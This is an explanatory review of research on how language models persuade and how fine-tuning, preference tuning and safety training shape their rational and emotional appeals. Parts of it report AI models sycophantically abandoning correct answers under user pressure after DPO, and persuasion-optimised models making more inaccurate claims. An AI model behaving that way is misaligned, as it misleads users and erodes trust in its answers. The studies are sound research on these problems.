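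Language models then wrote both sides of each conversation. The simulated user replied in one of 15 styles, such as asking for facts, venting, arguing or telling a personal story, and stopped once it had the information it needed. The researchers prompted the two sides separately so that telling the user to be argumentative wouldn't make the answers argumentative too. They ran every combination of question, style and model once with a minimal prompt and once with an instruction to persuade. This produced 6,000 conversations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2), and the half with the minimal prompt show the models' default style.

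The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each answer with up to three prominent techniques from a list of 40. To check the labels, two experts independently coded 53 answers and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.597 when averaged over techniques and 0.847 when pooled. The average is the better guide because pooling also counts their agreement that rare techniques are absent. Neither figure measures their agreement on logical appeals alone.

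The judge performed worse than the kappas might suggest. Its precision was 58.3 per cent, even though the researchers accepted any label that either expert had used, so roughly four in ten of its labels may have been ones that neither expert used. The choice of judge also affected the totals. In early trials, GPT-5 mini found more techniques than the experts did, and Gemini found fewer.

### What the models shared and where they differed

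The judge labelled 7,657 answers from the default conversations and found at least one technique in all but three. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 per cent of the answers, and framing, which presents a situation in a particular light, in 34.3 per cent. Reflective thinking, which invites users to examine their own reasons, was next at about 21 per cent, followed by encouragement at 19.6 per cent.

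The table shows the techniques that the researchers single out for each model, in percentage points above the average of all five:

| Model | More common than average |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Logical appeal (+9.2), evidence (+8.0) |
| Qwen3 | Positive emotional appeal (+11.1), affirmation (+7.3), encouragement (+5.4), shared values (+3.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reciprocity (+7.5), reflective thinking (+6.9) |
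| GPT-5 | Framing (+8.3) |
| DeepSeek V3 | None singled out |

These figures slightly understate the gaps, because each model is compared with an average that includes its own answers. If every model supplied the same number of answers, Claude Sonnet 4 made logical appeals in about 78 per cent of its answers, and the other four averaged about 67 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the most rational default on these questions, and Qwen3 had the most emotional. Qwen3 did not necessarily give fewer reasons, since the limit of three labels per answer could have left some of its reasoning unrecorded. The researchers attribute the differences between models to training data and post-training, but the audit did not test this explanation.

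### The subject mattered more than the model

Encouragement appeared in 53.1 per cent of answers in the mental health conversations, 33.5 points above the overall rate. Qwen3's rate was only 5.4 points above the overall rate. Affirmation, compliments and positive emotional appeals were also much more common in the mental health conversations.

Logical appeals showed the opposite pattern. They appeared in 82 per cent of answers in the simple explanations, 78 per cent in marketing and 75.9 per cent in politics, but only about 40 per cent in mental health, assuming the four subjects supplied equal numbers of answers. Without the mental health questions, the five models together would have looked considerably more rational. The mental health figures come from just ten questions, so a different ten could change them.

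The researchers conclude that the user's style of reply had little influence, and that the subject and the model mattered much more. The largest departures they report support this for the subject but not for the model:

| What varied | Largest reported departure |
|---|---|
| Subject | Encouragement in mental health: +33.5 points |
| User's style | Compliments after personal stories: +16.4 points |
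| Model | Positive emotional appeals by Qwen3: +11.1 points |

This comparison slightly favors the styles over the models, because there were 15 styles and only five models, and each style had fewer answers. Both differences made extreme results more likely among the styles. Even so, these figures give little reason to think that the model matters much more than how the user replies.

The researchers also predict that someone who uses Qwen3 for mental health support would get much more affirmation than someone who uses Claude Sonnet 4. That seems plausible, but the prediction combines each model's average across subjects with the subject's average across models. All five models might become equally supportive when a user is distressed, in which case the gap between the two models' averages would come mostly from the other three subjects.

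### What changed when the prompt asked for persuasion

When the models were told to persuade, logical appeals rose to 77.4 per cent, framing rose by 18.4 points to about 53 per cent, and reflective thinking fell to 3.7 per cent. Every model except Qwen3 increased its use of at least one technique by more than 20 points. The models seem to have become more assertive, giving more arguments for a conclusion and fewer invitations to think it over.

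However, the prompt that gave the models a persuasive goal also told them they were experts in simplifying complex information. Such experts would probably explain more even without trying to convince anyone. Giving the models the same role without the persuasive goal would show how much of the increase came from the role.

People trying to persuade tend to use more emotional language. Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018), in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, asked people to write five-star reviews of products such as toasters and films. Some had to persuade readers to buy the product, and others only had to describe its good points. The researchers scored the adjectives for emotionality from 0 to 9. "Wonderful" scores 6.98 and "perfect" 4.72, although both are very positive. The persuasive reviews averaged 5.48 and the descriptive ones 5.38, a small but statistically significant difference.

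The gap was larger when people could earn a dollar each time their words swayed a future participant. They averaged 5.06 when describing a novel they had loved, compared with 4.71 for people without the incentive. For a book they disliked, the averages were 4.45 and 3.84. Having to remember an eight-digit number while writing did not significantly change the effect, which suggests that people do this fairly automatically.

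People also used emotional language to persuade when it was probably a bad idea. In another experiment, some participants recommended a restaurant to a group of scientists, mathematicians and economic analysts. People in a separate test had said rational appeals would work better on this group. The participants still used more emotional adjectives than people who weren't trying to persuade anyone (4.18 against 3.97), and about as many as those who knew nothing about their readers.

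Rocklage and colleagues scored adjectives, while the audit counted techniques, so the two results don't establish that people turn to emotion when they want to persuade and models turn to logic. A text can gain both reasons and emotional adjectives. The large rise in framing could also include some emotion. One example of framing in the judge's instructions is the "good news" that quitting smoking can greatly reduce a person's risk, which states a fact and offers hope.

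The human result may not hold for every kind of writing either. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, Rocklage wonders whether people would use less emotion in a boardroom or a formal letter of recommendation. Researchers could compare people and models directly by giving models the same review and restaurant tasks and scoring their adjectives the same way.

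### Comparison with Reddit comments

Poungpeth and colleagues also had the judge label 372 of the most upvoted comments on the original Reddit posts. It found at least one technique in 63.4 per cent of them. Most of the techniques that were common in the models' answers were much rarer in the comments (the last three comment figures are calculated from the reported differences):

| Technique | Models | Reddit comments |
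|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | about 5% |
| Reflective thinking | about 21% | about 3% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | about 10% |

Part of the gap arises because more than a third of the comments contained no technique. Among the rest, about 36 per cent made a logical appeal and 17 per cent offered encouragement. The difference in encouragement therefore almost disappears, but the models still made logical appeals nearly twice as often as the commenters did.

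Negative emotional appeals were 10.3 points more common in the comments than in the models' answers, and testimony from people without expertise was 7.8 points more common. Threats appeared only in the comments. Compliments were about equally common in both.

The researchers measured how far each model's profile was from the comments. A lower divergence means a closer match, as does a higher cosine similarity:

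| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.152 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.165 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5 | 0.191 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.192 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.217 | 0.770 |

The paper describes Qwen3 as the closest to people, probably because of its emotional style. Qwen3 is the closest by divergence, but Claude Sonnet 4, which made the most logical appeals, is the closest by cosine similarity. With so few comments, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the furthest from the comments on both measures.

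Upvoted comments are also an odd sample of human advice. The bedtime question originally asked whether anyone else put off going to sleep, so a personal story was a natural reply. The politics example began as a news headline, so commenters were reacting to the news instead of answering a question. Commenters were also writing for a crowd of readers, who may upvote a good joke or an angry remark as much as a helpful answer.

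Larger comparisons suggest that people and models differ in which emotions they express, and that people are not simply more emotional. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared 138,758 Reddit comments with answers from older models, mainly GPT-4 Turbo. The model's answers scored 62 per cent higher for emotional support and contained 74 per cent more words about sadness, but 90 per cent fewer about anger. They also had 47 per cent fewer causal words, although their style was more analytical. Commenters used "I" and similar words far more, often because they were telling their own stories.

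Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found an even larger gap on 3,027 requests for personal advice. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of their answers on average, compared with 22 per cent for people. For example, when someone asked how to stop overthinking unanswered texts, GPT-4o began by saying that the anxiety was completely understandable. The human answer appealed to reason, suggesting that the person remember times when they had been unable to reply immediately.

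Model advice differs from professional advice in other ways. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that three models wrote longer answers than therapists, with more cautious words and a slightly more positive tone, while therapists referred to themselves more often. How rational or emotional a model seems relative to people therefore depends on which people it is compared with, and on whether the measure counts comfort, anger or both.

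### Simulated users and a judge from the same test

Simulated users may have drawn out more emotional answers than real users would have. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. The simulated users generally expressed more emotion (especially joy), revealed more about their lives and gave more positive feedback. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o mini, playing an ordinary user, wrote 418.

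In the audit, encouragement and affirmation were more common when the simulated user was venting. If the simulated users were unusually expressive, the measured rates for those techniques could be higher than in everyday use. The simulation could also affect the comparison between models, since each user's replies depended on the model's earlier answers. A warm first answer might lead to a more emotional reply, which would then prompt more warmth from the model. Comparing only the first answers would avoid this, because every model was first responding to the same question.

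Another concern is that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled its own answers as well as the other four models'. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own model's answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

Writing style may be the reason, since the answers in the audit had a recognisable style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so the choices showed no one's writing style. The judges no longer favoured their own choices when they didn't know who had made them.

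Both studies are about which answers a judge prefers, and a judge that prefers its own answers could still label their techniques correctly. But Gemini's high rates of reciprocity and reflective thinking, and its distance from the human comments, are the results that most need a second judge. The experts checked 53 answers, or about 11 per model if evenly spread, which is too few to show whether the judge treated one model differently.

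### When an answer counts as persuasion

The finding that nearly every answer was persuasive depends on a very broad definition of persuasion. One example in the judge's instructions labels an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as a logical appeal. All three examples contained at least one technique, which may have made the judge more likely to find one, although the judge left many Reddit comments unlabelled.

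Rocklage and colleagues define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change someone's thoughts, feelings or behaviour. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also treats intention as part of what separates persuasion from other influence. On that definition, explaining nicotine patches to someone who asked about them isn't persuasion unless the explanation also aims to change their mind. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Their rates are better understood as describing how models explain, reassure and frame things.

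A model can change people's opinions even when it isn't told to persuade them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The AI's Poker Face*, an experiment with 616 people on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some participants talked aloud with GPT-4o (November 2024 version) for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. No prompt told the model to persuade, and in one condition it had no assigned position either. People in that condition moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, relative to the control group.

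In those conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a judge model from another developer, found that GPT-4o reframed something the user had said 98 per cent of the time and introduced new evidence or examples 73 per cent of the time. The rate for evidence rose to 98 per cent when GPT-4o had to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, and to 88 per cent when it had to argue the opposite. When arguing the opposite, it also hedged and changed the subject much more.

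The same model therefore argued differently depending on its position. Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o already leaned towards one side, but add that the other side may have fewer widely accepted arguments. The models in the audit could choose their own positions, so some of the differences between them could come from the positions they took.

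## How supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning change persuasive style

The audit of advice conversations attributed the differences between its five models to training data and post-training, but did not test either explanation. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning could both produce such differences, in different ways.

Supervised fine-tuning at best copies the mix of styles in its example answers. If 60 per cent of them argue from evidence and 40 per cent tell a story, the model should argue from evidence about 60 per cent of the time. Preference tuning can shift the same 60–40 split until the model almost always uses one of the two styles.

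In his post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation. A blunt answer tells them to practise and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful. Both give sensible advice, so a rater choosing between them is mostly judging style.

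### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Suppose someone asks whether to fit a smoke alarm, and raters compare two answers that differ only in how they argue. One cites evidence from house fires and the other describes waking in smoke. The Bradley-Terry model turns the raters' choices into numbers. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

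P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If raters prefer the evidence-based answer 60 per cent of the time, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference in reward is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

Training then looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from its starting point, the reference model. A setting called β controls how heavily training penalises that movement. The best possible compromise has an exact formula:

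tuned(y) ∝ reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here reference(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and tuned(y) is the probability after training. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the same relation, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) rearranges to give the reward as β times the logarithm of tuned(y)/reference(y).

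The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers, so tuning multiplies the odds of the evidence-based answer by e^(0.41/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of evidence-based answers, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% |

With a β of 0.1, a preference that raters show only six times in ten becomes something the model does almost every time. The result also depends on the reference model that training starts from. If two developers used the same raters and a β of 0.5 but different reference models, one model could argue from evidence in 69 per cent of its answers and the other in 20 per cent.

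Real training only approximates the ideal the formula describes, because it usually stops before reaching the best compromise and uses rewards learned from a limited number of comparisons. Lambert points out that the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, so optimizing it too hard can make a model worse.

The Bradley-Terry model also can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a split between groups. If 60 raters in 100 always chose evidence and 40 always chose the story, the figures in the table would be the same. With a β of 0.1, the tuned language model would then almost never argue the way those 40 raters liked.

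The two answers in a preference pair rarely differ in only one way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer names Jacob Zuma. The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The rater may have cared only about the name, but training on that pair also rewards length, caution and pointing to sources.

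### What raters reward

Findeis and colleagues measured which traits go with winning answers in three collections of human preferences. Chatbot Arena holds the choices of volunteers who compare models online, MultiPref has ratings from experts and non-experts, and PRISM concentrates on controversial and value-laden topics. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded which answer in each pair showed more of a trait. The researchers then calculated a strength between −1 and 1:

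strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differed on a trait, and agreement is how often raters chose the answer with more of it. A strength of 0.10 could mean that the answers differed on a trait in half the pairs and that raters chose the answer with more of it 60 per cent of the time, as in the smoke-alarm example.

| The preferred answer… | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
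|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| provides more examples | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| has a friendlier tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| is more empathetic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Raters in Chatbot Arena also preferred confident statements (0.10) and slightly disliked answers that admitted limits or uncertainty (−0.05).

Findeis and colleagues therefore give some reason to expect preference tuning to increase both examples and warmth. The balance would depend on the data. Tuning only on Chatbot Arena would reward examples about five times as strongly as friendliness, while tuning only on PRISM would reward the two almost equally. A friendly tone isn't an emotional appeal, though it may make one more likely. In all three collections, length was more strongly associated with being preferred than examples or warmth were, and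 longer answers have more room for every kind of appeal.

These figures are correlations, and some of the labels are unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of pairs by hand and combined their answers. When both they and the judge marked factual correctness as relevant to a pair, the judge agreed with the combined label on which answer was more correct only 64 per cent of the time. Agreement was 84 per cent for confidence and 95 per cent for verbosity.

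The choice of rater seems to affect the strength of a preference more than its direction. On MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings favored the same traits as people's ratings, but more strongly. Its figure for formal language was 0.17, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for people. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore produce a more pronounced version of the same style.

Developers can also reward emotion deliberately. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes a small dialogue model from 2022 whose reward combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and lack of repetition.

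### Learning a habit from pairs that don't show it

Preference tuning teaches a model the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so the preferred answers need not be examples of what the developer wants. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this by tuning Llama 3.2 3B on pairs in which the preferred answer had more bold section headings than the rejected one, such as three against two. The model learned to write more headings, even when the preferred answers had fewer than it already produced. Supervised fine-tuning on those preferred answers would have reduced the number. The number did not increase when the researchers reversed the pairs or used answers with equal numbers of headings.

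The same could happen with statistics or sad stories. A model that usually gives five statistics might learn to give six from preference pairs in which the preferred answer had two and the rejected answer had one.

Blank and colleagues found that preference tuning can make a behaviour more common even when the preference pairs contain no examples of it. They measured sycophantic agreement by asking a model 1,000 questions that it answered correctly, then telling it that it was wrong. OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data, switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent after preference tuning with DPO. Only 11 of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in.

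The increase came mostly from which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the ratio between the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference.

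Blank and colleagues did not measure persuasive appeals. If these spread in the same way, a model could learn to make emotional appeals from preference pairs about coding and cooking, and a search of the data for emotional language might not reveal why. The effect would also depend on how the two teachers differ. If the preferred teacher made emotional appeals in half its answers and the rejected teacher made them in three quarters, training would push the student away from them.

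### Training a model to persuade

Two experiments trained models specifically to persuade people and measured how much this post-training changed the models' influence. Neither scored the mix of rational and emotional appeals.

In the larger project, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for an assigned side, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

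The researchers assigned one of eight prompts at random to each conversation. Six named a strategy:

- giving facts and evidence
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
- appealing to the person's moral values
- drawing out the person's views before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- using techniques from parliamentary debates

Another prompt described all six strategies and let the model choose, and the last, plain prompt just told it to be as persuasive as possible. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt.

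Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of training for persuasion on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. First, they used supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. Second, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one.

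Supervised fine-tuning had no significant effect on persuasion (+0.26 points), but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. The reward model increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one checkable claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of GPT-4o (August 2024).

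Picking replies did not change the Llama models themselves, so it was not preference tuning in the usual sense, but it shows how selection can make an occasional style normal. If one reply in five were full of facts, a set of 12 would include at least one such reply 93 per cent of the time, and a reward model that gave higher scores to factual replies could nearly always select it.

For the closed models, the reward model helped less, adding about 0.6 points on average. Two versions of GPT-4o differed more. The March 2025 version moved people 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, but the March version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size, and they estimate that ten times as much computing power for pretraining adds only 1.6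 points. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI changed, but the results suggest that versions of a model with the same name can differ considerably in how they persuade.

Across the three studies, changes that made a model more persuasive usually also made it give more information. The number of checkable claims accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between conditions. When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but when GPT-4o (March 2025) was prompted to give facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22 claims per conversation, against an average of about six, and 30 per cent were inaccurate.

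The errors themselves probably did not persuade people, since telling Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information made its claims less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

Counting checkable claims is close to counting rational appeals, so the study suggests that rewarding persuasion can make a model's style more rational in form. But the count includes invented statistics, and it would miss any frightening stories that a model added alongside facts.

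Dalmiere and colleagues separated supervised fine-tuning from preference tuning more directly. They removed most of the refusals from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it in three steps: first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments collected by Anthropic, and finally on pairs of those arguments in which one had changed people's minds more than the other. The last step used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO.

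They then showed 835 US adults texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Each person read texts from one source only, and all the models' texts were personalised:

| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| After conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| After adding supervised persuasive training | 0.178 |
| After adding preference tuning | 0.185 |
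| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised persuasive training increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a small to moderate effect. Preference tuning added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Dalmiere and colleagues note that this doesn't prove preference tuning had no effect. It reused the previous stage's arguments, so there may have been little left to learn. Its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also at least ten times lower.

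The supervised result seems to conflict with the one from Hackenburg and colleagues, who began with models that could already hold ordinary conversations and had instructions to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues instead compared a model trained on persuasive arguments with one trained only on conspiracy sites, so their model probably had more room to improve.

Dalmiere and colleagues measured how far people's attitudes moved, but not which kinds of appeal the texts contained. Preference tuning might have replaced half the statistics with stories and left the average attitude change the same. The supervised training might also have produced clearer arguments with the same mix of appeals.

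*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring style. More than 70 per cent of the persuasive texts from a Llama model relied heavily on the quality of the argument. The researchers then used DPO with just 3,000 examples to train models to choose strategies that suited the context, and the models' choices became more varied. Preference tuning can therefore move a model away from a mostly rational style when that is the goal, though ordinary preference tuning for generally helpful answers might not.

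### Comparing base models with tuned ones

Comparing a base model, which has had no post-training, with its tuned version shows the combined effect of every later stage.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of British texts and compared their continuations with what the human author wrote next. They scored six dimensions of style, including "overt expression of persuasion". This dimension reflects grammatical signs such as "should", "must" and verbs of urging, so it measures how openly a text argues but not whether it appeals to reason or feeling.

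The base version of Llama 3.1 405B stayed closest to the human style overall. The tuned version did well on many texts but failed completely on others, which all got nearly the same scores, including about 7.5 for persuasion. This looks more like a breakdown than a persuasive style. The tuned models were also told to continue in the same style, while the base models received only the text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

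A study of punctuation suggests that tuning can increase a stylistic habit in some models and remove it in others. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve tuned models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and two Llama models used none. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. Freeburg concludes that post-training removed the habit from Meta's models and amplified it in OpenAI's.

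Only the claim about Meta is based on a before-and-after comparison, and that comparison depends on four dashes. If both versions used dashes equally often, all four would appear in the base model's essays by chance about one time in 20. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4.1 used dashes before post-training.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) gives firmer evidence that post-training can move models in opposite directions, though on a different behaviour. It compared base and tuned models on whether they put a person's own preferences above cultural norms. Tuning moved Llama strongly and Qwen mildly towards personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms.

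Some habits are already present before post-training. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tested 13 base and tuned models on 24 stylistic features, such as hedging and starting sentences with "However". Every model diverged on at least 15 of them, and the tuned models diverged no less than the base ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components that make it agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Most of the important ones already existed in the base model, but tuning more than doubled the average effect of one group. This fits the formula for the tuned model, in which training multiplies the reference model's existing tendencies.

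### Did preference tuning cause the differences between developers?

The mathematics shows that preference tuning could create large differences in style from small differences in taste. That does not establish that it created the ones researchers have found, because developers' models differ in many other ways:

- Pretraining data. The classifier study described earlier could usually tell four developers' base models apart before any post-training.
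- Supervised fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that habits which Tülu 3, an open post-trained version of Llama 3.1, picked up at this stage sometimes grew and sometimes shrank during later training, but generally did not disappear.
- Safety fine-tuning, which can change which requests a model answers at all.
- Later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which might encourage step-by-step reasoning elsewhere.
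- System prompts. In the study by Milička and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo with ChatGPT's long system prompt wrote more like GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than like itself with a short prompt.
- Size, reasoning settings and the position a model takes on the question.

Models from the same developer don't always share a style. Milička and colleagues grouped models by their scores on the six dimensions and found that models from the same company usually did not group together. Findeis and colleagues compared newer OpenAI models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. GPT-5-Chat had a friendlier tone than GPT-4o (0.26 on their strength scale), GPT-5.1-Chat a less friendly one (−0.18) and GPT-5.3-Chat a friendlier one (0.14). The direction changed in the same way when Claude was the judge. The result of comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could therefore depend on which release is used.

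The same researchers found an even sharper contrast between two versions of Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. The version Meta entered in Chatbot Arena was more enthusiastic than the public one in nearly every comparison (0.95), and its responses were longer and more engaging. If both versions came from the same base model, as their shared name suggests, post-training must account for most of the gap, though it would still be unclear which stage was responsible.

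Preference tuning is a plausible cause of differences between developers' models in warmth, confidence and the number of examples, because raters demonstrably favour all three. But for any particular pair of commercial models, the published evidence can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

### Testing every checkpoint of an open model

Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 have public checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning, and their base models are public too. Researchers could give all four versions of each model the same requests for persuasive writing and the same ordinary questions, then use the same judge to count rational and emotional appeals.

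The base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Researchers could avoid this by giving all four versions the same opening lines to complete, as suggested earlier for Llama and Mixtral. They could also repeat the test in normal chat format with the three post-trained versions. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which studied how OLMo 3 checkpoints represent concepts of emotion, also took steps to avoid penalising base models for answering in the wrong format.

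If emotional appeals were equally common until DPO and then doubled, preference tuning would be the likely cause.

Researchers could strengthen the test by running DPO twice from the same supervised checkpoint, once with the original preferences and once with the labels reversed, as Blank and colleagues did. If emotional appeals rose in one run and fell in the other, the cause would be the preferences and not just the extra training. Repeating the runs with several values of β would show whether a weaker penalty produces a stronger tendency, as the formula predicts.

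No published study appears to have run this test for rational and emotional appeals. In the closest work, Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement in checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. DPO more than doubled the rate in OLMo 3 but slightly lowered it in Tülu 3. When they retrained Tülu 3 with OLMo 3's preference data, its rate also more than doubled. The difference between the two models therefore came largely from the preference data, which neither set of checkpoints could have shown alone.

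A test of persuasive style should likewise use at least two models and swap their preference data. The results would apply directly only to those open models. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to test their own systems, because they don't release intermediate checkpoints.

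## How safety fine-tuning changes the appeals that are observed

Safety fine-tuning can lower a model's measured rate of emotional appeals by teaching it to argue differently, for example without using guilt, or by teaching it to refuse the requests most likely to draw emotional appeals. Refusals change the measured rate even if the model argues the same way as before when it accepts a request.

### How refusals distort a profile

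Suppose researchers give three invented models the same 100 persuasion tasks. Half are practical, such as persuading a council to move a bus stop. The other half are sensitive, such as persuading a widowed parent to lend out their savings. Model A answers everything. Model B argues just as Model A does but refuses 40 of the sensitive tasks. Model C answers everything but makes fewer emotional appeals:

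| Model | Tasks answered | Emotional appeals, practical tasks | Emotional appeals, sensitive tasks | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60 | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| C | 100 | 12% | 48% | 30% |

Model B makes emotional appeals in 10 of its 50 practical answers and 8 of its 10 sensitive ones, or 18 of 60 overall. Models B and C look equally restrained if you read only the last column, but only Model C's style differs from Model A's.

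Refusals can also raise the rate. If Model B refused 40 of the practical tasks instead, it would make emotional appeals in 42 of its 60 answers, or 70 per cent. Similarly, a model that refused to write political arguments but wrote personal letters could look emotional.

Models refuse often enough that refusals can affect which appeals are observed. In the study of recipients' gender, GPT-5 refused to write 77 per cent of the political arguments. Refusals may also explain the missing Claude answers in the comparison of twelve models.

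### Correcting for refusals

The easiest remedy is to report how many tasks of each kind a model refused, and to give its rate of emotional appeals both per answer and per request. For Model B, the rate is 30 per cent per answer, which describes how the model argues when it complies, and 18 per cent per request, which describes how often users receive an emotional appeal.

Researchers can also compare models only on the tasks that all of them answered. On the 60 tasks that all three invented models answered, Models A and B both score 30 per cent and Model C scores 18 per cent, so the comparison correctly identifies Model C as the one with a different style. However, the remaining tasks depend on which ones the most cautious model answers. Here only 10 of the 50 sensitive tasks remain, and adding a fourth model that refuses different tasks could remove those too.

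Another option is to calculate separate rates for practical and sensitive tasks and average them. This brings Model B back to 50 per cent, but it assumes that the 40 refused tasks would have produced the same rate as the 10 it answered. If Model B answered only the mildest sensitive tasks, the estimate would be too low.

Bounds avoid that assumption. If a is the rate among answers and r is the share of tasks refused, the rate over all tasks must lie between these two values:

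lowest = a(1 − r)

highest = a(1 − r) + r

The lower bound assumes that none of the refused tasks would have drawn an emotional appeal, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have. Model B's bounds are 18 and 58 per cent. Model A's 50 per cent falls between them, so researchers could not claim that the two models argue differently. The distance between the bounds equals the refusal rate, so bounds work well for a model that refuses 2 per cent of tasks but are almost useless for one that refuses 77 per cent.

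All these remedies require deciding how to classify partial refusals. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a pamphlet recruiting young people to a terrorist group. The recommended answer declines, then explains how such pamphlets work, including their promises of belonging and their pressure to act quickly. Answers like this need their own category, because a word count or a careless judge could record these descriptions as emotional appeals when the answer includes them as a warning.

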